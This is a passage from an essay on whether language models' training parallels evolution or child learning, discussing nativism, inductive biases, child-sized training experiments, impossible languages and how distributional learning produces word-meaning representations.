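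### Learning from minds that already have the equipment

Natural selection had no human text to work from when it built whatever equipment people have for language. The first speakers had nobody to imitate, though later generations evolved among people who talked. A language model trains on trillions of tokens written by people who already had that equipment. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the related point that all the networks it discusses are trained to approximate a symbolic system, such as natural language, computer code or mathematics.

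Training a network on human writing weakens the case for convergence. Suppose a network and the brain represent word meanings in the same way, and we want to know whether that is the only good way. If it is, two independent systems would probably share it, say with probability 0.9. If there are many good ways, the probability of a match might be only 0.1. A match would then favor "only one good way" by 9 to 1. But a network trained on people's writing might match the brain even if there are many good ways, say with probability 0.8. The match would then favor "only one good way" by just 0.9 to 0.8, or about 1.1 to 1. These numbers are invented, but a match is clearly much weaker evidence when one system has learned from the other.

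The problem is serious for van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro's *Nordlyd* paper, which treats training as a Darwinian process. *The Darwinian mind of the machine* explains the linguistic abilities of language models by convergent evolution in "environments of pure text". Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move through water, which neither of them made. Language models, however, adapt to text that humans wrote using the very abilities the models are said to have evolved independently.

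Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, reason similarly about consciousness. They think we should assume by default that aliens who behave in sophisticated ways are conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious. They withdraw this assumption for machines designed to mimic the outward signs of human consciousness. In workshop slides, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) add that the mimicry argument doesn't apply to AI that isn't built on mimicry, and that a mimic that began to evolve independently would be an intermediate case. Some current language models may be similarly intermediate, because they start from human text but developers then train them further by rewarding correct solutions to problems.

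In an earlier conversation with Wright, The Cognitive Revolution's *Understanding AI "Understanding"*, Labenz recalled the investor Martin Casado's blunter version of the difficulty, that people created the concepts and language models learn them from us. Wright partly answers this by pointing out that people did not choose the numbers in a network's embeddings. Text never shows how the brain represents "tiger", so a network can't copy that representation from it. But text does show which things people group together and which differences they care about, and a network can use this even if nobody wrote the numbers down.

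Labenz replied to Casado that networks can probably form concepts even where people have none, and that one has to look at data other than text to find out. Rothschild's survey of AI is discouraging on this point. He argues that only systems with extensive training on natural language reason well across many subjects, and he kept this claim when he lightly revised the survey in May 2026. He thinks this is because language leaves out nearly everything that people don't care about. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. If he is right, human writers have already made many of the decisions about what is worth representing, and a network trained on their text did not have to make them independently.

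### What text can reveal about its writers

The same dependence on human text may strengthen the case for recovery. Pretraining lowers a network's average prediction error, which one can split into two parts:

average error = H + D.

H is the error that would remain if the network gave every possible next token its correct probability, given how people write. It is above zero because nobody can foresee every word. D measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct ones. It is zero if they match throughout and positive otherwise. Training can't reduce H, so it can lower the error on this kind of text only by reducing D, which means bringing the network's predictions closer to what human writers would put next.

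In a story, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, and her brother moves them to a jar while she is out. When she comes home, she looks for them in the... Most writers would continue with "drawer", because they understand what Anna believes. A network that has learned only which words tend to occur together has little basis for predicting "drawer" over "jar". A network that tracks what characters believe will predict this story and many others better. Ku and colleagues similarly argue that accurate prediction requires implicit inferences about the events a text describes. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) allows that the mechanisms behind an AI's mimicry might be functionally equivalent to the neural mechanisms behind human behavior. In that case, learning to imitate people could amount to recovering the process behind what they do.

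Recovery would also give a different explanation of why training takes only months. The network would have a huge number of examples of what evolution had already produced, so it would not need to go through a long stretch of evolution at high speed. This explanation fits "reverse engineer" better than "reinvent", and it makes Wright's comparison with millions of years of natural selection less apt.

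But D depends only on the network's probabilities, not on how the network computes them. Many different mechanisms could produce the same probabilities, and therefore the same text. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different mechanisms or materials can realize the same mental ability. Block illustrates it with Martians who behave just like humans but whose minds work differently. For example, one mind might draw a conclusion from English sentences by applying rules to them directly, while another first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logic explicit. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent. The idea that consciousness is equally flexible is more controversial. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue that it can arise in different physical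 media, against critics who think humanlike consciousness might need our biology.

This objection doesn't refute Wright's claim about function, because he allows for different mechanisms. But the text a model produces doesn't support his looser claim that the mechanisms are often close enough. There are also specific reasons to expect the procedures to differ. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-3 receives "940" as a single token but "941" as "9" and "41". A network that receives numbers in such pieces may well learn a way of adding that no person or calculator uses.

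No network brings D to zero, and the remaining errors can help show what a network has learned. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. People who can count to 30 can also count to 29, so GPT-4 had not fully recovered human counting. It also decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Ku and colleagues warn, however, that a failure may reflect the wording of a question rather than a missing ability.

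Other errors look more human. When GPT-4 estimates the probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't, the two don't reliably add up to 1, and they deviate in much the same way as people's estimates. Some language models, like people, are more likely to accept an argument as valid when its conclusion is believable. An ideal reasoner would make neither mistake, so convergence on the ideal solution can't explain them. They resemble the calculator's 0.9999999. The models may have copied such judgments from text or recovered the habits behind them, though brains and networks might also develop similar shortcuts independently.

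### What would count as evidence

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, separates tests of a model's behavior from probing studies, which look for information in its internal activity, and from interventions, which change that activity to see what happens to the output. With these methods, the following observations would count for each standard:

- Same function: the model does the job on material unlike its training text, and disabling one part of the network disrupts that job much more than others.
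- Same procedure: the network goes through the same intermediate steps as people, and changing one of these steps changes the answer in the way that a theory of the human procedure predicts.
- Same machinery: the physical parts that carry out the steps work like brain cells and their connections.
- Convergence: networks develop the same structure from data that no language user produced, such as recordings of natural sounds.
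- Recovery: the model handles new problems as people do, including making human mistakes that its training text doesn't contain.
- Copying: the model's accuracy depends on how common the wording or the answer is, and it drops when someone rephrases a problem without changing its meaning.

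## What an untrained network brings, and how much language it needs

Wright's second premise is that a network starts training without the equipment that children inherit. A transformer's initial random weights contain no information about any language, including what "tiger" means, but its architecture still makes some patterns easier to learn than others. The more the architecture contributes, the less training has to do, and the weaker the comparison with evolution becomes.

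### Why every learner has a bias

A learner can do better than chance on new material only if it has an inductive bias, meaning that it favors some generalizations over others. Suppose a program has to sort strings of words into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. It has the right answers for a hundred strings, and three new strings remain. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label those three, and all eight are consistent with the hundred answers. Each new string is grammatical in four of the labelings and ungrammatical in the other four, so a program that treated all eight alike could only guess, even if it had a million more answers about other strings.

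A bias can be hard or soft. A hard bias rules a hypothesis out, as Chomsky's parameters rule out any grammar that none of their settings can produce. A soft bias only makes a hypothesis improbable at the start. A child who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the strict question rule described earlier would just barely favor it after the ten questions that count for it by 1,024 to 1. If the rule's probability had started at zero, no number of sentences could have raised it.

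In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to commentaries on their work about language models and linguistics, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that the biases of large networks are mostly soft. A network that can memorize randomly assigned labels can represent almost any pattern, so its hard limits explain little about how it generalizes. They single out two soft biases, information locality and low sensitivity, that seem to match properties of language.

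Information locality is a preference for patterns that connect nearby words. It suits human languages, where words that help predict one another, such as "tall" and "man", tend to be close together. Attention can use any earlier token in the prompt, so the network can still learn distant connections, though with more difficulty.

The sensitivity of a rule is the number of places in the input where a single change would alter the output, averaged over all inputs. Take a row of five switches, each on or off:

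| Rule | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Is the first switch on? | 1 |
| Are most of the switches on? | 1.875 |
| Is an odd number of switches on? | 5 |

Under the last rule, flipping any switch changes the answer, so a learner biased toward low sensitivity will find it the hardest of the three. Grammar is mostly like the easier rules. The choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject, and replacing most of the other words doesn't change it. It would be strange for a language to have a rule like the last one, such as requiring "are" whenever a sentence contains an odd number of words with the letter "e".

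Neither bias is specific to language, since a learner of melodies or weather records could use both. The commentators Rawski and Heinz object that these biases belong to particular network designs and so are specific. Futrell and Mahowald reply that by this standard every learner would count as specialized. Cognitive scientists normally call a learner general if its biases don't restrict it to one subject, and a transformer's biases clearly don't.

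Attention is more suspect, because engineers designed it to find connections between words that aren't next to each other. *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, a supplement to Dupre's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on innateness, raises the possibility that transformers therefore start with something like a preference for dividing sentences into phrases, the same bias many nativists attribute to children. It also cites a 2020 study by McCoy, Frank and Linzen, who found no such preference in several other kinds of network.

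The training task matters as well as the network's design. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time, to turn statements into questions. The networks learned a rule based on word order. Futrell and Mahowald report that when Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same data with a more realistic training objective, their networks learned the rule based on phrases. People chose that objective, so the result supports the Finite Ape reviewer of Wright's book, who thinks Wright credits training with too much.

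The vocabulary also exists before the first training step. Software chooses the word pieces by keeping those that occur often in a collection of text, and Yang and colleagues built a separate vocabulary of 32,768 pieces for each of their training collections. So even a network with random weights receives its input in chunks that reflect the statistics of English. It has no information about what any chunk means, which was Wright's main point. His premise is right about word meanings but wrong if it means that the network favors nothing until training begins.

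### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by their fifth birthday, according to an estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses. Yang and colleagues list estimates of 15 to 55 million and 6 to 60 million for the same age. Recent large models, such as Meta's Llama, train on tens of trillions of tokens.

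If a token is about three-quarters of a word, ten trillion tokens are 7.5 trillion words. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need more than a million years to hear that many, and one who heard 2 million a year would need almost four million years. These figures happen to resemble the spans of evolution Wright discusses, but they measure only listening time.

The ratio isn't an exact measure of the child's advantage either. Training usually goes over the same text several times, while a child hears most sentences once. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues passed 10 million words through a network ten times, so it processed 100 million. A child also hears words in situations. When a parent says "ball" and rolls one across the floor, the timing alone is a clue to the meaning. Children who are blind from birth still learn to talk, so sight can't be essential, but they have touch,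 sound and other people to learn from.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that extra information helps only a learner that can use it. When someone says "ball" in a busy kitchen, the word could refer to many things, and each is another hypothesis for the child to consider. There is also evidence that children ignore much of the information available to them. A network trained on text alone therefore may not have a harder job than a child, and its successes may not be more impressive for lacking that information.

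In 2024, Vong and colleagues tested how much a simple learner could get from this kind of experience. They used recordings from a camera that one child wore on and off for about a year and a half, including the speech it picked up. One network turned the images into lists of numbers, another did the same for the words, and training made the lists for a word and an image more similar when the two had occurred at the same time. The researchers then gave the system a word and several new pictures, and took the picture whose list was closest to the word's as its answer. It did about as well as CLIP, an image classifier trained on far more data. It was worse with things that vary a lot in appearance, such as toys. The experiment is encouraging for people who think children can learn words without much special equipment, but matching "ball" to a picture of a ball is much simpler than learning grammar.

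For grammar, the main effort is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition in which researchers train language models on only 10 or 100 million words. Competitors may change the network, the order of the material or the learning procedure. They have shown that models can learn some grammatical abilities from far less text than usual, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the results preliminary and says they offer encouragement to both sides. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text failed, on a fairly strict test, to learn two of the restrictions on English questions that children master before school.

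### Removing the sentences that give the answer away

Even a small collection of sentences contains some examples of almost every kind, so researchers delete the relevant ones to test whether a learner needs them. If a network still learns the rule those sentences illustrate, they weren't necessary for learning it, and their rarity in what children hear is no longer a reason to think the rule is innate.

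Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained language models on text from which they had removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", where "a" is unusually used with a plural. The models still generalized to such phrases. Misra and Mahowald's explanation, in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, is that other constructions in the text provide indirect evidence.

One odd phrase is not much of a challenge to nativism. Yang and colleagues chose four of the classic cases instead:

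- Questions, where the speaker has to move the main auxiliary and not just the first one.
- Islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word can't come from. One can ask "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Reflexives. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word can't be "himself", even though a boy is mentioned.
- "Wanna". It can replace "want to" in "When do you want to laugh?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?"

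The researchers assembled collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters of it transcribed speech, to match what children hear by the age of five. They deleted the sentences that directly reveal the rules from one version of each collection and left them in another at their natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for reflexives. A further collection of 100 million words, with nothing deleted, represented what children have heard by early adolescence.

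To test a network, they gave it 500 pairs of sentences for each of nine types of construction. One sentence in each pair was grammatical and the other was a close but ungrammatical match. The network passed if it gave the grammatical one the lower perplexity, which is

perplexity = e^(average error per token),

where the error is −ln p, as in training. A perplexity of 50 means that the network was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The transformers scored as follows, with GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on 40 gigabytes of text, for comparison:

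| | 10M words, revealing sentences removed | 50M, removed | 50M, kept | 100M, kept | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 54.1% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Reflexives | 52.8% | 65.1% | 62.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 75.2% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

Yang and colleagues stress that all four scores were above chance after training on only 10 million words of text with no direct evidence. This counts against the claim that nobody could learn anything about these rules without innate grammar. Adding the revealing sentences back made no consistent difference, so the debate over how often Nina heard them may matter less than either side thought. Scores on islands and reflexives improved with more text.

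The scores for questions, Chomsky's standard example, are much less impressive. The transformers were barely above chance and showed no sign of improvement as the text grew tenfold. Yang and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it by counting short sequences and can't divide a sentence into phrases. Yet after 10 million words without the revealing sentences, it scored 60.7% on questions, better than the transformer, and 77.4% on "wanna", practically the same as the transformer. So a score slightly above 50% on these two tests doesn't prove that a network has learned a rule about phrases. The evidence from islands and reflexives is stronger, because the 5-gram model scored only 58.3% on islands and did worse than chance on reflexives.

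Children eventually do better than the networks. In the studies that Yang and colleagues collected, children between 3 years 2 months and 4 years 7 months formed questions correctly 38% of the time, and children up to 5 years 11 months 80% of the time. With reflexives, accuracy rose from 57.5% soon after the fourth birthday to 89.4% soon after the sixth, a level the transformers didn't reach after training on 100 million words. The figures aren't on the same scale, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out while the networks compared two finished ones, but the children's scores climb steeply over a year or two, unlike the networks' scores.

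The kind of text matters too. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored 25.6% on "wanna", far worse than guessing, presumably because encyclopedia writers hardly ever use the word. GPT-2's low score probably has the same cause. GPT-5.4, a much larger recent model, scored more than 90% on all nine types, which suggests the test is reasonable, but GPT-5.4 learned from far more text.

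If networks lack something that children have, one might try building it in. Yang and colleagues did this in several ways with 10 million words of text. In one version, they adjusted the attention scores to follow a grammatical analysis of every sentence. In another, they imitated a small child's short memory by subtracting a penalty from the score of each earlier token,

penalty = 0.6ᵗ × distance,

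where t counts the passes through the text. During the first pass a token ten places back lost six points, which practically hid it from the network. After ten passes the penalty was down to 0.06. They also tried a short first phase of training on strings of nested brackets.

The networks with grammatical analyses did best on broad tests of English grammar, followed by the short-memory version. On the four classic cases the gains were smaller and uneven. The analyses helped with questions and reflexives, while brackets combined with short memory helped with islands. It's surprising that the analyses didn't help more, because software had worked out how the words in each English sentence depend on one another, which is more help than most nativists think a child gets. Yang and colleagues tried only one way of building in each bias, and they caution that other settings might work better.

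### Word order without examples

*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) applies the same method to a pattern common across languages. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". The adjective specifies the kind of thing, and the numeral then counts things of that kind, so the word that combines with the noun first in meaning also stands closest to it. Words like "these", which linguists call demonstratives, combine last and stand furthest away. In a sample of 576 languages, 472 follow this pattern.

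People seem to expect the order of modifiers to follow their meaning, even in a language they have just started learning. In 2014 Culbertson and Adger taught adults an artificial language using only phrases with a single modifier, the equivalents of "these dogs" and "fluffy dogs". When the learners had to combine modifiers, they mostly chose the order that follows the meaning. They all already spoke a language, but later experiments found the same preference even in people whose own language goes against it.

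To put a network in a similar position, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld went through about six million sentences from Wikipedia and found 148,367 with a noun that had several such modifiers. They replaced these with versions that kept only one modifier per noun. Then they trained transformers of three sizes on the result, each five times from different random weights, and compared the probabilities of the two orders in 150 test items:

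preference = log P(these two dogs) − log P(two these dogs).

The smallest networks preferred the human order in 76% of cases, the medium-sized ones in 73.3% and the largest in 70%. The smallest networks had an average preference of 1.12, which means the human order was about three times as probable as the other.

An obvious explanation is that the networks keep words together that often occur together. Researchers measure this with pointwise mutual information,

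PMI = log [ p(noun, modifier) ÷ (p(noun) × p(modifier)) ],

which is high when a pair is more frequent than the separate words would lead one to expect. Adjectives had the highest average in the training text (3.24), followed by numerals (2.59) and demonstratives (0.82), so a learner that put the most strongly associated word next to the noun would usually get the order right. But when Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld checked individual items, this measure agreed with the networks' choices only 52% to 54% of the time. Whatever produced the preference, it wasn't mainly the association between particular words.

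The networks may have learned the order from a simpler source, phrases with articles. The filter counted demonstratives, numerals and adjectives but not articles, so phrases like "the two dogs" could stay in the text. A network that treats "these" much like "the" could get "these two dogs" from them. That fits the strongest result, since the two smaller models chose the human order for demonstratives with numerals 94% of the time. It doesn't explain why the preference for "these fluffy dogs" was weak, because "the fluffy dogs" could stay too. People show the opposite pattern, with their strongest preference for demonstratives before adjectives. So the networks and people favor the same order, but possibly for different reasons. The networks also processed their 100 million tokens up to forty times, whereas Culbertson and Adger's learners needed only a short lesson.

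### Languages that nobody speaks

A learner that picks up human languages easily might just be good at learning anything. Some linguists think this is true of language models and makes them useless as evidence about people. Moro, Greco and Cappa argued in 2023 that one of linguistics' main discoveries is the existence of impossible languages, which would work well for communication but children can't learn in the normal way. If a network learns those as readily as possible languages, it must be learning differently from children.

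In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this by training models on altered versions of English. One rule reversed the word order. Another moved all the even-numbered words to the front, which would turn "The tall man saw two dogs" into "Tall saw dogs the man two". Every altered version was harder for the models to learn than English.

Information locality would explain part of this. Moving the even-numbered words separates "tall" from "man", so a network that learns nearby connections most easily is at a disadvantage. But reversal leaves neighbors next to each other, so some other preference must explain that case.

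The result is still in dispute. Bowers and Mitchell, in one of the commentaries, say that only two of the altered languages were harder than English and that the study found no need for linguistic priors. Futrell and Mahowald, who are defending their own study, say this misreads both the findings and the conclusion. They concede that present models don't share all human biases and can learn languages that people don't speak. They add that humans may be less selective about which languages they can learn than the argument assumes, since people in an experiment by Musso and colleagues (2003) learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language.

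If models do learn human languages more easily, they are harder to use as evidence against nativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the case against nativism needs a learner without a bias toward human language, and Kallini and colleagues' result suggests that the models have that bias. Opponents of nativism could answer by showing that the bias is general, like a preference for nearby connections, and helps with language because it matches a property of human languages. That is plausible for the even-numbered rule, but nobody has shown it for every difference between English and its impossible variants.

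### What this means for nativism

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models make so few grammatical errors that they are now the best available theory of language. He concluded that linguists should give up Chomskyan theories and the innate knowledge those theories require. On this view, a child never has to learn a separate system of abstract rules, so the question of how she could learn one doesn't arise.

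Critics immediately replied that children learn from far fewer words. One of them, the linguist Roni Katzir, also has evidence about what the models fail to learn. English speakers can't ask "What will Selim wash his car and sell?" but they can ask "What will Selim wash and Anna sell?", where "what" is the object of both verbs. Yang and colleagues report that Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) found that models weren't sensitive to exceptions like this one. A model can get the restriction on islands mostly right and still miss its exceptions, which suggests that it has learned something less general than the rule linguists describe.

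Dupre raises a more basic doubt, that the most compact way to predict text may not contain a grammar like a person's. A nativist wants to explain what people know about their language, but text also reflects what writers believed, whom they were addressing and what they could remember. If Dupre is right, good performance on pairs of sentences would leave the original question unanswered. Futrell and Mahowald think critics too often infer that a model trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words. Children learn from sound waves, they point out, and nobody infers that children can represent only sounds. The two think the success of language models supports the tradition that explains language by general learning from use. In their view, it doesn't rule out innate biases, but it does show that the biases a learner needs can be softer, and less specific to language, than linguists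 in Chomsky's tradition assumed.

That is a weaker conclusion than Piantadosi's, and the evidence supports it better. Children might still have hard, specifically linguistic biases, since an experiment with a network shows only what some learner can do. But at least for islands and reflexives, a nativist can no longer argue that children must have these biases because learning would be impossible without them.

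Wright rejects the anti-nativist reading for a different reason. In *The Alien Mind of AI*, a conversation with Steven Pinker recorded in May 2024, he argued that language models do not vindicate the blank-slate view of the mind. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution two years later, he said that training plays the role of both natural selection and learning. If he is right, a trained model's fluency is no evidence that humans start with nothing, because the model acquired during training what humans have at birth.

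Pinker made a related point in emailed comments for Scientific American's *Is Chomsky's Theory of Language Wrong?*, where he contended that none of Chomsky's critics had produced a model of language acquisition without any innate structure. A transformer wouldn't be an exception, since it starts with attention and a preference for some patterns over others. But as Dupre notes, hardly any of the critics believe in a blank slate. Their actual view is that none of the innate structure is dedicated to language, and Wright's reply doesn't address it.

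The experiments with small collections matter more to Wright's argument than he acknowledges. If a network with random weights could learn English from 30 million words as well as a five-year-old, training would not have to make up for a lack of evolution, because the child's own data would be enough to produce both the equipment and the language. His argument requires networks to fall short when they get as many words as a child and to catch up when they get far more. Scores on islands roughly fit this pattern, rising from 68% after 10 million words to 95% for GPT-2. But they would also fit it if networks had no missing equipment to build and gradient descent were just an inefficient way to learn. The child-sized experiments can't separate the two explanations, because they compare networks that all started from random weights with children who had already inherited whatever evolution provides.

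## How training produces representations of word meaning

Wright's main evidence for his third premise is the map on which "shoe" lies nearer to "boot" than to "tree". He finds it almost miraculous that a network produces this map from strings of symbols alone. But what words mean affects where people put them. People write about wearing shoes and boots, and about planting trees. A learner can therefore work out a good deal about how words are related from the words around them. Linguists call this distributional learning.

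### Counting neighbors

Suppose that someone searches a text for four nouns and notes, at each occurrence, which of four other words stands nearby. In this invented example each noun occurs 20 times:

| | wear | muddy | grow | old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shoe | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| boot | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| tree | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| bush | 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The word "old" is no help, because it goes with everything. To discount such words, one can use pointwise mutual information, the measure from the research on word order, which allows for how common each word is. "Shoe" accounts for 20 of the 80 pairs in the table and "wear" for 14, so chance would put them together 20 × 14 ÷ 80 = 3.5 times. They actually occur together 8 times, which gives an association score of

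log₂(8 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 1.19.

A score of 1 means that the pair is twice as frequent as chance would make it. If we count pairs that are rarer than chance as zero, the table becomes:

| | wear | muddy | grow | old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shoe | 1.19 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| boot | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| tree | 0 | 0 | 1.13 | 0 |
| bush | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |

Each row is now a list of numbers that stands for a word, much like an embedding. The usual way to compare two such lists is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

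cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b).

The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. For "shoe" and "boot" it is (1.19 × 0.78 + 0.42 × 1.00) ÷ (1.26 × 1.27), or about 0.84. For "shoe" and "tree" it is 0, whereas the raw counts would have given 0.37, only because both words occur with "old". "Shoe" and "boot" come out as similar because they have the same neighbors. The table doesn't record whether they ever occur together.

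"Tree" and "bush" get a similarity of exactly 1 because the table has no column for a word like "climb" that would separate them. A table built from real text would have thousands of columns, but the method would still be better at finding related words than synonyms. "Hot" and "cold", for example, will always look similar because people use them in the same kinds of sentences.

### From counting to predicting

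A language model doesn't make a table like this, but learning to predict pushes it toward the same result. Take a stripped-down model that receives one word, w, and has to predict the next, c. It has a list v for each word it may receive and another list u for each word it may predict. To score a candidate, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, which is written u · v. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If its predictions are as good as possible, the scores must be

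u(c) · v(w) = ln p(c | w) + k = PMI(w, c) + ln p(c) + k,

where k is the same for every candidate c. The score is thus the association score from the table (with a different base for the logarithm) plus a term for how common the candidate is. Nobody has to program this in, since it follows from making the prediction error small.

Gradient descent gets there in small steps. Each time c follows w in the text, the list for w changes by

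η × (u(c) − average u),

where the average gives each candidate the weight that the model gave it as a prediction. The list for w moves toward the word that actually came next and away from the words the model expected. "Shoe" and "boot" come before many of the same words, so they receive many of the same pushes and end up close together, even if they started far apart.

A large network has more freedom and could keep "shoe" and "boot" far apart in its embeddings, then learn in its later layers to treat them alike, but it would have to learn everything about footwear twice. It also has only a few thousand numbers for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens, so it can't give every token its own dimension. Putting similar words close together saves space and lets whatever the network learns about shoes carry over to boots.

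### Family trees, paragraphs and word2vec

The idea that a word's meaning depends on the words around it is much older than language models. The Finite Ape reviewer of Wright's book quotes the linguist Martin Joos, who in 1950 defined the meaning of a word element by how likely it is to occur with each of the others. In 1957 J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." But putting the idea into practice required a machine that could itself set the numbers used to represent words.

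In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network of 90 units on facts about two twelve-member families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Given "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to name Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs themselves didn't show any similarities between people. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through them 1,500 times, and tested it on the other four. He did this twice from different random weights, and the network got all four right the first time and three the second. It couldn't have done this by memorizing which people went together, because the right answers in the test had never occurred with those people during training.

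The network learned distinctions that nobody had given it, but only where they improved its predictions. It had to represent 24 people with six units. One unit came to separate the English from the Italians, another represented a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. None of the six represented the person's sex. The gender distinction that Wright describes was in the separate units for relationships, one of which represented the sex of the person to be named. Hinton's explanation is that words like "aunt" and "nephew" already settle the sex of the answer, so knowing the sex of the starting person doesn't help. He thought that adding a relationship like "spouse" would have made the network more likely to represent the starting person's sex.

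In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) proposed distributional learning as an answer to the poverty of the stimulus in vocabulary learning. An American seventh grader learns 10 to 15 words a day, less than one of them from direct teaching. She reads fewer than 50 paragraphs a day, and tests of children's reading suggest that about one word per 20 paragraphs goes from unknown to known, which accounts for fewer than three words a day. She must somehow also be learning words that she didn't come across that day.

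Their explanation was that every paragraph improves a reader's knowledge of many words that aren't in it. They tested this with latent semantic analysis. This method starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph, and gives less weight to words spread evenly over many paragraphs. It then compresses the table so that about 300 numbers represent each word.

The representations of word meaning come mostly from compression, which Landauer and Dumais illustrate with three houses. Jack estimates that house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 apart. If he adds that all three stand on one straight road, the longest distance must equal the sum of the other two, so his estimates must be slightly wrong. Adjusting them all in proportion gives 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Fitting thousands of words into 300 dimensions similarly corrects each estimate of how similar two words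 are, using the other estimates. "Gears" and "brakes" may never occur in the same paragraph, but both occur with "cars", so they end up near each other.

Landauer and Dumais found that the method's scores on a synonym test improved, per paragraph of text, at about the same rate as schoolchildren's. Most of the gain came from indirect links of this kind. *Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) likewise reports scores that overlap with people's on standard vocabulary tests. The method started with no information about language, so this is good evidence that a general learner can acquire much of a vocabulary from text. But it doesn't explain how grammar is learned, because it ignores word order and can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". It also learned from print, so it doesn't explain how small children learn their first words.

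In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, which replaced the table with a small network that predicts a word's neighbors, much like the simplified model above. Language models later combined such embeddings with attention.

This history is awkward for Wright. Landauer and Dumais agreed with nativists that children must have some powerful mechanism for learning words, but they thought it was a general one that children use to build the map during their own lives. If so, the map in a language model corresponds to something a child learns. She would inherit the mechanism for learning it, and the closest counterpart to that mechanism in a network is gradient descent together with the architecture, which people designed.

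### The same word in two sentences

Word2vec has only one list of numbers for each word, so its list for "ball" mixes the meanings of the sphere and the dance. Hinton had already written in a footnote that because words like "bank" are ambiguous, a network has to process the whole phrase, rather than one word at a time, to get from form to meaning.

Attention makes this possible. Imagine lists of only two numbers, one for social events and one for physical objects. "Ball" starts at (2, 2), "charity" at (4, 0) and "wall" at (0, 4). Suppose that attention adds half of the more relevant word's list to the list for "ball":

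- In "threw a ball for charity", "ball" becomes (2, 2) + ½ × (4, 0) = (4, 2).
- In "threw a ball at the wall", it becomes (2, 2) + ½ × (0, 4) = (2, 4).

The cosine similarity between "ball" and a pure social event, (1, 0), is now 0.89 in the first sentence and 0.45 in the second. A real transformer repeats operations like this over dozens of layers, with lists of thousands of numbers.

The calculation works for these sentences only if the model can use the words both before and after "ball", as Google's 2018 model BERT does. The models behind chatbots can't use the words after it, so their list for "ball" is the same in both sentences. The difference appears in the lists for "charity" and "wall", which the model uses to predict whether the next sentence is about guests or a broken window. If the sentence started with "For charity", the list for "ball" could change too.

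A person who hears "John threw a ball for charity" may briefly picture a flying ball, then realize that "ball" means a dance. A chatbot's model keeps the list of numbers it computed for "ball" and represents the correction in the lists for later words. Both arrive at the right reading, but the steps may well be different.

### Finding the features

In a real network no single number stands for "social event". A feature is usually a direction that involves many numbers at once, and a network seems to represent more features than it has dimensions, which it can do because only a few of them matter at any moment. Interpretability researchers often separate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which they train on the first one's internal activity. It turns a list x from the language model into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

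f = max(0, Wx + b), rebuilt x = Vf + c,

error = |x − rebuilt x|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f).

Training sets the weights W, V, b and c. The first part of the error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes every active entry in f, so nearly all entries are zero for any one piece of text. The researchers then name an entry based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

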